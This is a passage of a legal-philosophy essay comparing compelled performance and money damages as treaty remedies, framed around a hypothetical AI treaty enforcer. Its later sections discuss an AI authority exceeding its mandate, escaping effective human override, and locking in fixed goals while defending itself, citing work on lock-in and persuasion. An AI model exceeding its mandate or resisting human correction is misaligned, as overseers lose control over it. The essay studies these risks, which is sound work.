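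As an account of the articles, though, the implicit option is hard to reconcile with article 29, under which a state that pays for one summer's water still owes the next summer's. And if every treaty already contained an option to pay, NAFTA's drafters would hardly have needed to write one. Posner and Sykes admit that restitution is in tension with their theory, and suggest limiting restitution to cases such as seized land or ships. They note that the legal scholar Joost Pauwelyn takes the opposite view, that a state should not lose a legal right without its consent.

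Posner and Sykes also disagree with the principle in *Chorzów* that unlawful takings should cost more than lawful ones. In *ADC v Hungary* (2006), Hungary had taken over two Cypriot companies' investment in Budapest's airport. The tribunal held that the taking was unlawful, so it awarded the companies the investment's value at the time of the award, which was higher than when Hungary took it. Posner and Sykes would have awarded the earlier value plus interest, because a government that pays for all the harm it does already has the right incentive. The *Chorzów* court would have replied that a promise not to take property has to mean more than a promise to pay for it.

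Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that the choice of remedy depends on its aim. A remedy meant to deter every breach must take away the promisor's entire gain, adjusted for the chance that the breach goes undetected. A remedy meant to permit efficient breach need only cover the promisee's loss. She also reports Posner and Sykes's point that a tribunal with limited remedies can allow more cheating than a system in which each state decides for itself how to respond.

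Many of the difficulties Posner and Sykes identify with pricing breaches come from poor enforcement. A government may retaliate too much because its own producers like the new tariffs, or too little because sanctions would hurt its own consumers. Penalties have to be larger where breaches are hard to detect. Each side may also treat the other's retaliation as a fresh breach and respond. An enforcer that detected every breach and moved the right sum between treasuries would avoid these problems, so free enforcement would make their system work better too.

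Their argument against compelling performance would hold even if enforcement cost nothing. They think renegotiation can work between two states on a narrow subject, but not among the 153 members the WTO had when they wrote. Suppose a subsidy is worth $800 million to the government paying it and costs forty other governments $10 million each. Ending it would cause a net loss of $400 million. If an enforcer would end the subsidy unless all forty agreed to let it continue, the government could offer each of them $12 million and still be well ahead. But if 39 accepted $10 million each, the last could demand almost $410 million for its consent. Each government would therefore want to be the last to agree, and they might never reach a deal. The river treaty avoids this problem because it has only two parties, but many of the most important treaties do not.

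### Brazilian cotton

The dispute over American cotton subsidies shows how a state can delay compliance under the WTO rules. Brazil brought the case in 2002, arguing that the subsidies encouraged American farmers to grow too much cotton and so depressed the world price. By 2005 the WTO's judges had largely agreed. The United States ended one programme but kept others.

In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate against the United States by $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies, plus an amount that varied with American use of export credit guarantees. If the total was large enough, Brazil could also suspend protection for American patents and copyrights. This option mattered because higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt Brazilian buyers too.

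Brazil announced its retaliation in early 2010. Before the retaliation began, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund to help Brazilian cotton growers while Congress prepared a new farm law. The United States stopped paying in autumn 2013. In October 2014, it agreed to pay a final $300 million and tighten its export credit guarantees, and Brazil dropped the case.

Bello could cite this as an example of a state buying its way out, since the United States paid for several years while subsidies that broke the rules continued. Jackson could answer that both governments treated the payments as temporary and that American law did change. The remedy also combined a property rule with a liability rule. Brazil had to consent, as under a property rule, but the annual price matched the figure the arbitrators had set for one group of subsidies. Brazil could hardly have held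 out for much more than its retaliation was worth.

The money also went only to Brazil, although the subsidies had harmed other countries too. They hurt farmers in West and Central Africa, who depended on cotton far more than Brazil did and would also have benefited if the subsidies had ended. Benin and Chad, which took part in the case as third parties, could have brought their own cases, but a threat from Benin to stop buying American goods would have put little pressure on the United States.

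An AI enforcer could have blocked the subsidy payments in 2005 without forcing any legislator to vote for anything. The United States would then have had to buy a release from every member with a valid complaint, so it would have needed Benin's consent as much as Brazil's.

Since that settlement, the system has weakened. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, which stopped hearing appeals in December 2019. A member that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot decide the appeal. The rules do not authorise retaliation without a binding ruling, so the member may be able to avoid both complying and paying. In 2020 a group of members including the European Union and China agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join.

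### Old treaties with a new enforcer

If an AI enforcer became available, it could change the effect of these rules without any state amending a word.

| Rule | Effect today | Effect with free enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the breach and keep performing (articles 29 and 30) | Depends on pressure from other states | The enforcer opens the gates |
| Restitution (article 35) | Tribunals seldom order it against a state's will | The state returns what it took, unless an exception applies |
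| ICSID award ordering more than payment | Foreign courts must enforce only the payment | The state must obey the whole award |
| Clause allowing payment instead of restitution | The state may pay | The state may still pay |
| Binding WTO ruling | The losing member can hold out and accept retaliation | The losing member must comply, unless the rules let it pay |

States may have accepted such strict duties partly because nobody could make them comply. The treaties they expected to be enforced give this idea some support. In investment treaties, where investors can seize a state's assets abroad, states limited enforcement by foreign courts to money, and in NAFTA they added a right to pay damages instead of returning property. In trade treaties, where retaliation hurts, they capped the amount of retaliation.

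The European Union is one exception. Its treaties let its Court of Justice fine a member state that ignores a judgment, with a penalty that keeps growing until the state complies, much like the French *astreinte*. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every day it continued to disobey a ruling on asylum seekers. The members agreed to this system knowing it was meant to make them comply. So we can't assume that states always want an option to pay, although EU members have much more in common than the parties to most treaties and can leave if they dislike the result.

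Some of the rules would also need changing before anyone enforced them literally. Article 35, on restitution, makes an exception for a disproportionate burden, but articles 29 and 30 do not. Suppose the upstream state shuts the gates in breach of the treaty and they then jam, so that, as in the earlier example, it can release the water only by demolishing the dam. A court today would surely find a way to avoid ordering the demolition, and if it didn't, the upstream state would ignore the order. An enforcer applying articles 29 and 30 as written might have no ground for refusing to compel the release, because it is expensive but possible, and a state that caused the problem cannot easily plead necessity.

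Perfect enforcement would also change the value of promises that states have already paid for. Suppose both governments expected, when they signed the river treaty, that the upstream state would deliver the water in only four summers out of five. If each summer's delivery is worth $120 million to the downstream state, the promise was worth an average of $96 million a year, and the downstream state would have paid no more than that. If an enforcer now guarantees delivery, the downstream state gains an average of $24 million a year that it didn't pay for.

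The upstream state could say that this was not the bargain. Its neighbour could answer that the treaty promised water every summer, and that the price was low only because the neighbour expected to be cheated. That answer is persuasive about the water, since a state has no right to profit from its own bad faith. It is less persuasive about the method of enforcement, because the upstream state agreed to release the water but not to let anyone else open the gates.

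## What compulsion as the default would do to sovereignty

An upstream government that objects to someone else opening its gates will probably call it a violation of sovereignty. People use that word for several things, and compelled performance harms some of them far more than others. Five are worth separating:

- the capacity to bind itself, so that other states can rely on its promises;
- the final choice, when performance falls due, whether to perform;
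- control of its own institutions, such as its ministries, legislature and dams;
- self-government over time, meaning that citizens can change what earlier citizens decided;
- equality with other states, regardless of size or wealth.

A default of payment affects all five as well, since collecting damages is also compulsion.

### A ship at the Kiel Canal

Dupuy, the arbitrator who ordered Libya to perform its oil concessions, treated a binding commitment as an exercise of sovereignty. The best-known statement of that idea is in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany, which was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, turned the ship away, although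 it had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* lost eleven days waiting and two more going round Denmark.

Germany argued that its rights as a neutral were so essential to its sovereignty that it could not have given them up in advance. The Court disagreed, holding that although a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The judges would have read a doubtful clause in Germany's favour, but they thought this one was clear. The German judge, Schücking (1923), dissented because he regarded the right of passage as a servitude, a right over someone else's territory, and thought such rights should limit the territorial state's sovereignty as little as possible.

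The Court's argument supports compulsion where a state's capacity to bind itself is concerned. If an enforcer can hold an upstream state to its word, that state can charge its neighbour for a reliable supply of water over thirty summers rather than a doubtful one. If the law allows only payment, a state can promise only to perform or pay. That is often enough, but an offer to pay compensation for an invasion would do little to convince a frightened rival that a rising power will not attack.

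However, the Court decided less than a defender of compulsion needs. It ordered Germany to pay 140,749 francs for one past refusal. It rejected the claimants' request for a higher rate of interest if Germany missed the deadline, saying that it "neither can nor should contemplate such a contingency". Since it would not plan even for late payment, it was not deciding whether anyone could seize the canal's locks. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, an article on the case, argues that the Court circumvented the tension between sovereignty and binding rules, and that description seems accurate. As with the river treaty, a state can agree to a duty without agreeing to a method of enforcing it, unless the treaty names the enforcer.

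### How governments protect themselves at home

Two years before the *Wimbledon* judgment, in *The Amphitrite*, an English court let the British government do much what Germany did. According to *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, the government had assured a Swedish shipping company during the First World War that its ship could leave if it landed a cargo at a British port, but then refused to let it go. Rowlatt J held that there was no valid contract because the Crown cannot "fetter its future executive action", which has to depend on what the community needs at the time. Germany lost with a very similar argument when Britain and three other states later sued it over the *Wimbledon*, although a treaty is a more solemn undertaking than an assurance to a shipping company.

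The *Amphitrite* rule protects a government more than a default rule of money compensation would, because without a binding contract the government owes no damages either. The government keeps the final choice but loses the ability to bind itself, and after the decision a shipowner had less reason to trust such an assurance. Rowlatt J made an exception for commercial contracts. In *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co. Ltd v The Corporation of Southport* (1926), Lord Birkenhead said that public bodies cannot make contracts incompatible with the powers they hold for public purposes, but the court upheld an agreement not to raise electricity prices because it served a commercial purpose. The river treaty would be hard to classify, because selling water for money looks commercial but becomes a question of survival in a drought.

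Section 21 of the UK's *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* is milder. A claimant can get damages from the Crown, but a court may not order specific performance against it, grant an injunction against it, or make it hand over land or other property. In place of those orders, the court may only declare the parties' rights and rely on ministers to respect the declaration, which leaves the final decision with them. British courts regularly compel private parties to do these things, so the cost of enforcement cannot be the whole reason for exempting the state.

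The exemption has become narrower. LCCSA's *Davidson v Scottish Ministers* (2005), a solicitors' association's note on a House of Lords decision, explains that the exemption covers only claims based on private-law rights, such as contractual rights. Parliament has also excluded section 21 from public procurement disputes, most recently under the Procurement Act 2023, with effect from February 2025. A sceptic may add that the British state wrote the remedies for its own broken promises, so section 21 is better evidence of what promisors want than of what they are entitled to.

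### Paying for the freedom to legislate

American law offers a more careful defence of payment. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising accounting treatment that let the buyers operate with less capital. In 1989 Congress withdrew most of that treatment, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued in *United States v Winstar* (1996). The Supreme Court held seven to two that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages.

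The government had argued that a promise not to change the rules gives away part of Congress's power to legislate. American courts will not read a contract that way unless its terms are unmistakably clear. Justice Souter, writing for a plurality (the largest group of judges who agreed on the reasons, though not a majority), answered that the contracts only shifted a risk. Congress could pass whatever law it liked, and the government would pay for the banks' losses. On his reasoning, an order preventing the 1989 Act from applying to the banks would have restricted Congress's power.

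If he is right, money compensation separates two questions that compulsion combines: who decides whether to perform, and who bears the loss. With compensation, the upstream parliament could vote to keep the water, and its taxpayers would pay the damages. Under compulsion, the state decides when it signs the treaty, and afterwards it can only ask for a release or use an exit clause.

The plurality recognised that money does not always leave the power intact. If a government promises a company a tax exemption, taxes it anyway and has to refund the tax as damages, the company is in effect exempt. A very large award can have the same effect. A provincial government in Pakistan refused the mining company Tethyan a lease on the Reko Diq copper and gold deposit, and in July 2019 an ICSID tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay the company about $5.8 billion. That was nearly as much as the $6 billion loan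 the International Monetary Fund had approved earlier that month to steady Pakistan's economy. The award helped bring about a settlement close to performance, in which Pakistan agreed in 2022 that Barrick Gold, one of Tethyan's two owners, would develop the deposit.

Perfect collection would make such cases more common, because a poor state could no longer delay payment or hide its assets. In the earlier example, the missing water costs the downstream state $2 billion, and the upstream state can raise only $500 million. If the enforcer would take all the upstream government's money for keeping the gates shut, that government would formally have a choice but would in practice be coerced into opening them.

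The comparison with a robber is unfair in one respect. If the enforcer has measured the harm correctly, the sum is ruinous because the harm is enormous, and a state has no right to inflict $2 billion of damage on its neighbour for $500 million. That is a good reason for the upstream state to open the gates, but it still leaves the state with no real choice. For the largest promises, then, allowing payment preserves the final choice mainly for states that can afford to pay.

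### Restraint, transfer and legislation

Compelled performance interferes with a state's own institutions to different degrees, depending on what the state promised. It often interferes least when the state promised to refrain from doing something. If the upstream state has promised not to build a second dam, the enforcer can block deliveries of concrete while every ministry continues to work as before.

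Restraint is more intrusive when it stops a law from taking effect. In the *Factortame* litigation, Spanish-controlled fishing companies challenged a 1988 British Act that kept their boats off the British register, contrary to European law. The House of Lords first held that it could not grant a temporary injunction against the Crown. The European Court of Justice then ruled that national courts must set aside any such rule if it alone prevented them from protecting rights under European law. In 1990 the Lords granted the injunction, and ministers had to stop applying part of the Act. But nobody made Parliament vote for anything, and the United Kingdom remained free to leave the European Union, as it did in 2020.

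When an enforcer compels a state to hand over a ship or a sum of gold, the transfer is usually quick and the enforcer then has nothing more to do with the state. Territory is the exception, because the state loses all its institutions there and the inhabitants get a new government. The transfer leaves the ministries in the capital untouched, but it changes far more for the people of the province than a court order normally does.

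Compelling a state to legislate would interfere with its central institutions. Suppose a state has promised to enact a carbon tax and its parliament rejects the bill. The enforcer could threaten the members until they pass it, but then their vote would decide nothing. It could treat the tax as enacted and collect it, which would replace the parliament for that purpose. Or it could fine the state for each day of delay, as the Court of Justice did with Hungary. Parliament could then still reject the bill, though the state would pay for it, so here a default of payment protects parliament's power to decide. The states could also avoid much of the problem by drafting the treaty to require a result instead of a particular law. If they promise to cut emissions by 40 per cent, each parliament can choose between a tax, a ban and a subsidy, and the enforcer would need to intervene only if a parliament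 chose none of them.

Forcing a state to pay money can intrude on its sovereignty as much as forcing it to perform. Britain, Germany and Italy wanted only money from Venezuela when they blockaded it in December 1902 over unpaid debts and the losses their citizens had suffered in its civil wars. They captured or sank Venezuelan warships and shelled coastal forts. Under the settlement of February 1903, Venezuela set aside 30 per cent of the customs revenue from its two main ports to pay foreign claims. A year later an arbitration tribunal in The Hague held that the three blockading powers should be paid before the creditor states that had not used force.

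The Argentine foreign minister, Luis María Drago, protested during the blockade that a public debt could never justify armed intervention. The Drago-Porter Convention of 1907 adopted only part of his view. The states that joined it agreed not to use armed force to recover contract debts owed to their citizens, unless the debtor state refused arbitration or failed to comply with the award. The Convention still allowed forced payment after a fair hearing.

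An AI enforcer could take the money directly from the customs account, without sending warships. This would spare lives, but the government would still lose the revenue that pays its teachers and police. If the debt were large enough, the enforcer would in effect be deciding which public services to keep. Opening a set of gates each July would interfere much less with the state's institutions, which is a reason to doubt that payment is always the gentler remedy.

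### Promises made by earlier governments

The consent that mattered in *Wimbledon* was the state's, but the people who have to live with a treaty may not have been alive when the state signed it. By the last summer of the river treaty, everyone under thirty will have been born after the government signed it, and most of the voters who elected that government may be dead or retired. It is not obvious why those voters' agreement should bind anyone else.

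Part of the answer is that citizens inherit benefits too. The downstream state paid in advance, and if the upstream government spent the money on railways, people born later still travel on them. Public debt raises the same difficulty, yet few people conclude that each generation may repudiate it. Making money compensation the default would also bind people who never agreed, since they would have to fund any damages, but it would let them choose between supplying the water and paying.

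That choice matters most when the promise gives the other state very little. Suppose a government expecting to lose an election signs a fifty-year treaty with a friendly neighbour, promising not to raise its top rate of income tax above 20 per cent. If the next government breaks the promise, the neighbour loses almost nothing, so expectation damages are close to zero and the new government can raise the tax. Under a default of compulsion, it would need the neighbour's permission. Any government with a foreign ally could then use a treaty to stop its own voters from changing its domestic policies.

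The same reasoning applies to promises that most people would want to last. A new democracy might sign a treaty against torture because it fears what a future dictator will do. As with the drained wetlands, the other governments' losses would be tiny, so damages would be too small to restrain him, while an enforcer that compelled performance might. Compulsion lets an earlier majority protect people from a later government, and whether that is welcome depends on what the promise protects. Letting future voters leave a treaty after several years' notice would solve the problem of the tax, but a dictator could use the same right to leave the treaty against torture.

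One of the treaties cited to the Court in *Wimbledon* shows how long a bad bargain can last. In 1903 Panama granted the United States the use and control of a canal zone "in perpetuity", with all the powers it would have if it were sovereign there. Panama had declared independence from Colombia only two weeks earlier, American warships had helped keep Colombian troops away, and a French engineer signed for the new state. Panamanians resented the treaty for decades. After deadly riots in 1964 the two governments began to renegotiate, and in 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the canal at the end of 1999.

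A perfect enforcer could have kept the 1903 treaty with Panama in force for as long as the United States wanted. Washington could still have chosen to release Panama, but it did so partly because holding Panama to the treaty risked unrest and sabotage, and the enforcer could have removed that risk. Making money compensation the default remedy would hardly have helped Panama, which could not have afforded to pay what the canal was worth.

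### Rich states, poor states

Letting states pay damages instead of performing treats them equally in law but favours rich states in practice. If the damages for one dry summer are $120 million, a state with annual revenue of $5 trillion collects that much in about 13 minutes, while a state with annual revenue of $2 billion needs about three weeks. The rich state can therefore treat most of its promises as optional, which the poor state can't afford to do. If the damages are accurate, the other party has no financial loss, but it has still learned that a rich neighbour can take what it promised to leave alone.

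Under compulsion, the rich state needs the other government's consent to be released from its obligation. It may still buy that release, and its money still helps, but the other government can refuse or demand a share of the gain. The downstream state would also be freer than it is now, when it depends every summer on whether its neighbour decides to open the gates.

Compulsion helps weak states to the extent that they agreed to fair terms, and many did not. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Some states negotiating the Convention wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. They withdrew the proposal, and the conference adopted a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not invalidate treaties obtained through it. A government that signs because a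 larger state threatens to cut off its loans or close a market is therefore bound.

The *Wimbledon* case concerned a treaty that Germany signed in 1919 under the threat of renewed war. The threat came long before the Charter, and the Court did not discuss whether Germany had consented freely. So the leading judgment on treaty-making as an exercise of sovereignty upheld a promise that article 52 might well invalidate if a state extracted it the same way today.

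Replacing compulsion with expectation damages does little for the victim of a bad bargain. Suppose that a poor state, threatened with the loss of its aid, agrees to sell mining rights worth $1 billion for $100 million, then changes its mind before the buyer has paid. The buyer expected to gain $900 million, so the state owes that amount in damages. It keeps control of the mine, which may matter a great deal to its citizens, but the wealth goes to the buyer either way. Protecting weak states therefore depends on which promises are binding rather than on the remedy for breaking them.

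An enforcer with a mandate over voluntary agreements would have to decide which agreements are voluntary, and advanced AI may make that harder. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost any person or group into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the weaker side had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the transaction. For treaties, the enforcer would have to check how each state came to agree before compelling performance.

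A strict test could also prolong wars. Most peace treaties follow a defeat, and the losing side signs because the alternative is worse. If the enforcer refused to uphold any promise made under pressure, a losing state could not make a believable offer of peace, and the winner might fight on until the loser was no longer a threat. Article 52 reduces this problem because it voids only treaties obtained by unlawful force, so a state that defends itself lawfully can still impose terms on its attacker. But the enforcer would then have to decide which side had used force lawfully in each war, and states disagree about almost nothing more bitterly.

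### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated, and so unfree, if another agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs, even if it never does. The downstream state is dominated in this sense today, because its neighbour could shut the gates in any July. An enforcer would end that domination, but both states would then be subject to the enforcer, which would be much stronger than either.

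Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent authority with a limited task, such as verifying compliance with treaties. He assumes that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, that human institutions can formally override or dissolve it, and that they must reauthorise it periodically. He thinks it still fails the test, because a formal override matters little if nobody can use it in practice. People dominated by a human institution can replace its officials or narrow its powers, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Rost thinks political theory does not yet have an account of what control over such an agent would mean.

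Rost also expects the limits on the enforcer's task to erode. Legislatures may hand over more subjects because the system performed well on the first, it may exceed its mandate in an emergency and everyone may approve afterwards, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. An enforcer that already has to watch the reservoir all year might soon be supervising the farms that draw on it. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligent singleton would share the habits of human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. Bostrom may be right about the machine, but that does not answer Rost, because in the first two of Rost's three routes people willingly give it more to do or approve what it has done.

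Rost's argument is weaker where people can check results without understanding how the system reaches its decisions. He himself suggests that a workable design might have to limit such a system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. Anyone can check a compelled release of water by reading the gauge at the border, but if the enforcer announces that the missing water was worth $137 million to the downstream state, neither government can tell whether the figure is correct. Payment can therefore be a worse default than compulsion for accountability.

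The enforcer could also last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI systems with roughly human abilities would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Such an institution could store exact digital copies of its goals in many places and use error correction to keep them intact. For difficult decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original system, which would have had no time to drift, and take a majority vote among copies with slightly different experience. Little on Earth could dislodge the institution if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

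They claim only that this is feasible, and they are more confident that the information would survive than that designers could remove every source of drift. But they mention a use very close to the enforcer, in which states that disagree could design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them the military means to uphold it. They also list central enforcement of international agreements among the requirements of a stable world. These requirements are largely the same whatever the degree of stability, so societies that have met them may need little more to become much more stable. States that build an enforcer for thirty-year treaties might therefore end up with a permanent one without having decided to.

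*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a permanent institution could still allow change from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting, while resisting all others. An enforcer designed this way would uphold treaties and the right of future voters to leave them on agreed terms. It would still have to judge whether a vote was genuine, and nobody could overrule it if it was wrong.

If the enforcer is a general system with the power to defeat any army, and states instruct it to accept money when a promisor prefers to pay, making payment the default changes only how it uses that power. It could still open the gates whenever it chose, so Pettit's objection applies in full. Even collecting the money may require that much power, because a strong state could order its banks to ignore the enforcer and could send troops to defend them.

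Payment reduces the enforcer's power only if the states build a weaker enforcer. Suppose the upstream state deposits $240 million with a neutral bank, and the enforcer can only release $120 million from it for each summer when the gauge shows no water. This enforcer needs no soldiers and cannot touch the rest of the treasury. However, the deposit covers only two summers' damages, while thirty summers' would come to $3.6 billion. After two payments, the downstream state depends on its neighbour to refill the account. A larger deposit would protect it better but tie up more of the upstream state's money.

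A system with narrow powers can also secure performance. A controller on the dam that can only release the agreed volume each July has far less power over the upstream state than a system that can empty the state's treasury. So the range of things the enforcer can do matters more for non-domination than whether it delivers water or money. But soldiers could quickly disable the controller, and protecting it from them would again require something stronger than the state.

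## Which remedy parties would choose, and for which promises

States can agree to limit a powerful enforcer to collecting money if they fear it, or to have it compel performance if they fear a broken promise. A default rule applies only when their treaty doesn't specify a remedy. If both governments understood the default and could change it freely, the choice of default would hardly matter. In practice, negotiators overlook the question or run out of time, and a government that asks for a particular remedy reveals something about its plans.

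### What a request for a clause gives away

An obvious default is the term most parties would have agreed on, since it saves them from writing it. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a "penalty default", which the better-informed party dislikes, is sometimes better because that party has to reveal what it knows to get a different term.

One of their examples was the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court held that the miller could not recover his lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee the loss. A miller with a lot at stake therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care and charge more. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Consequential Damages Clauses*,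 describe defaults as adequate ready-made terms that sophisticated parties replace when they want precise control over their risks.

In the river treaty, the upstream government knows best whether it plans new farms that will need the water. It can keep such plans secret if payment is the default, but if compulsion is the default, it has to ask for a right to pay instead. Its neighbour can then respond by offering a lower price or building its own reservoir.

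Making payment the default would also reveal which downstream states badly needed the water, because they would have to ask for compulsion. The upstream state, which has the only dam, could then raise its price, so a downstream state might prefer to keep quiet and risk receiving money instead of water. This is a modest argument for making compulsion the default between states, and it assumes that an upstream state that wants the right to pay instead of delivering is strong enough to get it.

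The law can have different defaults for different promises. In *A Dual Approach to Contract Remedies*, Knobler (2012) argues that some contracts are commitments to perform and others are commitments to perform or pay. He points out that the American commercial code already has different rules for merchants and non-merchants.

### What companies choose

Eisenberg and Miller (2015), in *Damages Versus Specific Performance*, looked for clauses on specific performance in 2,347 contracts of public corporations. Most of the contracts had none. The clauses appeared in 53.4 per cent of mergers and 45.1 per cent of asset sales, and much less often in loan agreements, though every type of contract had some. Contracts that departed from the default rule on specific performance also tended to depart from the defaults on arbitration, jury trials, the choice of court and lawyers' fees. Some contracts may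 therefore lack a clause because the parties gave little thought to disputes, rather than because they preferred money.

The low rate for loans is weak evidence of which remedy parties prefer, because a borrower promises money and has to pay money under either one. Other companies may have left the clause out because they preferred damages, or because they doubted they could enforce an order, a doubt Arbel found among litigants in Israel. If enforcement were free, only the preference for damages would still be a reason to leave the clause out.

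Mergers in Delaware, whose law governs most large American deals, give some idea of what happens when enforcement improves. In 2001 the Delaware judge Leo Strine ordered the food company Tyson to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP. He then told merger lawyers that his court would swiftly enforce clauses providing for specific performance. A later study by Theresa Arnold and colleagues found such clauses in 85 per cent of 1,000 merger and acquisition contracts from 2010 to 2019, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. Eisenberg and Miller had found them in about half of the merger contracts they examined from 2002. The samples differ, and other things changed in those years, but the rise is what one would expect if companies want performance once they can rely on getting it.

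The lawyers whom Arnold and colleagues interviewed favored specific performance because they thought judges would be uncomfortable awarding damages large enough to cover the losses from a failed merger. They therefore expected that damages would never fully compensate their clients. If an enforcer awarded the full sum, some of these companies might be content with money.

Remedies also affect prices. In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $12 billion more than its shares had been worth. When he tried to withdraw, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he eventually did. The agreement also let Twitter recover that premium if he broke it. In *Crispo v Musk*, a 2023 case brought by a shareholder, a Delaware court said such clauses were unenforceable penalties, because the company itself loses little when its shareholders miss out on a premium.

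Aggarwal, Choi and Min (2025), in *Contractual Remedies in Mergers*, studied 49 mergers that were pending when the decision came out, 35 of them under Delaware law. Share prices fell for the Delaware companies that had agreed to be bought. The combined value of buyers and targets also fell, so the loss of the remedy did more than move money from one side to the other. Lawyers then changed their contracts to get around the decision. Among 232 agreements signed in the year before and the year after it, about half of the later ones had a clause that did this, for example by letting the company collect the premium on its shareholders' behalf.

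Delaware deals with such a clause had lower premiums than those without one. *Merger Deal Tightness* similarly found that agreements that bound the buyer more tightly were more likely to close but had lower premiums. Buyers seem to pay less when they are more tightly bound, much as an upstream state would charge more for a promise it could not escape. Aggarwal and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result on premiums, because the parties settle the price and the other terms together.

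In some earlier studies, sophisticated parties did not rewrite their contracts after the law changed, even contracts for government debt. If treaties are as slow to change as those debt contracts, many would still have no clause on remedies long after an enforcer became available, and the default remedy would apply to them.

### Agreed remedies that courts refuse

Courts do not always grant the remedy that parties choose. Chen-Wishart (2017) writes in *Contractual Remedies* that courts will not let parties secure performance by agreeing to a specific performance clause or to exorbitant damages. She defends this because she thinks the law should leave people some freedom to change their minds. American courts also traditionally kept their discretion over whether to order specific performance, though Delaware courts now usually defer to the clause.

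The rule against exorbitant damages, called the penalty rule, takes its modern English form from *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) states the test as whether a clause's burden is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance; only then is the clause a penalty. That interest need not be financial. In a case decided alongside *Makdessi*, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the charge helped to run the parking scheme. American law has no comparable allowance for wider interests.

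The English test would suit treaties better. If a state builds a banned missile, its rival may suffer no measurable loss but still has an obvious interest in the ban, which could justify a $1 billion fine.

Free enforcement weakens one reason for the penalty rule. If the enforcer may open the gates itself, it is hard to object that a fine pressures the government to open them. A large fine is still dangerous when the government cannot comply. If its gates jammed, an upstream government would have to pay $1 billion unless the treaty excused it.

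Ulen would generally let agreed remedies stand unless something was wrong with how the parties made the contract. In 2024 Delaware largely adopted this approach for mergers by passing a law that lets merger agreements include penalties. Aggarwal, Choi and Min (*Merger Remedies Unbound*, 2025) welcome the return of clauses like Twitter's but think the law is too broad. Managers may agree to inflated fees that serve themselves rather than their shareholders. The fees can also keep out rival bidders, and consumers suffer if a merger that reduces competition goes through.

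Governments could misuse agreed remedies in similar ways. A ruinous penalty would bind later governments much as the treaty capping income tax would. Two oil exporters might also promise each other to keep prices high, and if an enforcer upheld whatever remedy they chose, fuel buyers everywhere would pay more.

### Harder bargaining and shallower promises

Guaranteed enforcement also changes what states are willing to promise. In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon argued that states must first agree on terms and then enforce them, and that what makes enforcement easier can make agreement harder. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer.

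Suppose two states can share a gain of $100 million a year, and an equal split would give each $50 million. One of them could get $60 million a year instead by holding out for a year before signing. If the deal will last three years, that state would give up $50 million to gain $30 million, so it signs now. If the deal will last thirty years, it could gain $300 million by holding out. The other state can make the same calculation, and they may go years without a deal.

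Fearon was writing about states that enforce their own agreements. A perfect enforcer would probably have the same effect, because a government could no longer accept poor terms knowing it could break the treaty later.

In a related argument, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom wrote in 1996 that states may comply with most treaties because the treaties require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that compliance is high although punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. A state that promises to cut its missiles from 500 to 490, when it was already going to scrap ten old ones, will comply perfectly. A promise to cut them to 100 would create a strong temptation to cheat, and states will not make such a promise without some means of punishing cheats.

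By this reasoning an enforcer would make deeper agreements possible, but it might also lead states to promise less on paper. Suppose, as in the earlier example, both sides expect the upstream state to deliver its 500 million cubic metres in only four summers out of five, for an average of 400 million. With an enforcer, they might write 400 million into the treaty. Compliance would rise from 80 to 100 per cent while the average amount of water stayed the same. Downstream farmers would still gain, because a steady 400 million is easier to plan for than 500 million in most years and nothing in the others.

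Some agreements may be possible only if they have a way out. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that governments signing a trade agreement do not know which industries will later demand protection. An escape clause lets a government suspend its promise when pressure from those industries becomes extreme. Using the clause has to carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time, but the penalty has to be lighter than that for abandoning the agreement. Breach now provides a rough escape, which an enforcer would remove, so a government that foresees trouble will insist on a clause or refuse to sign.

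### Deals that fail because nobody believes them

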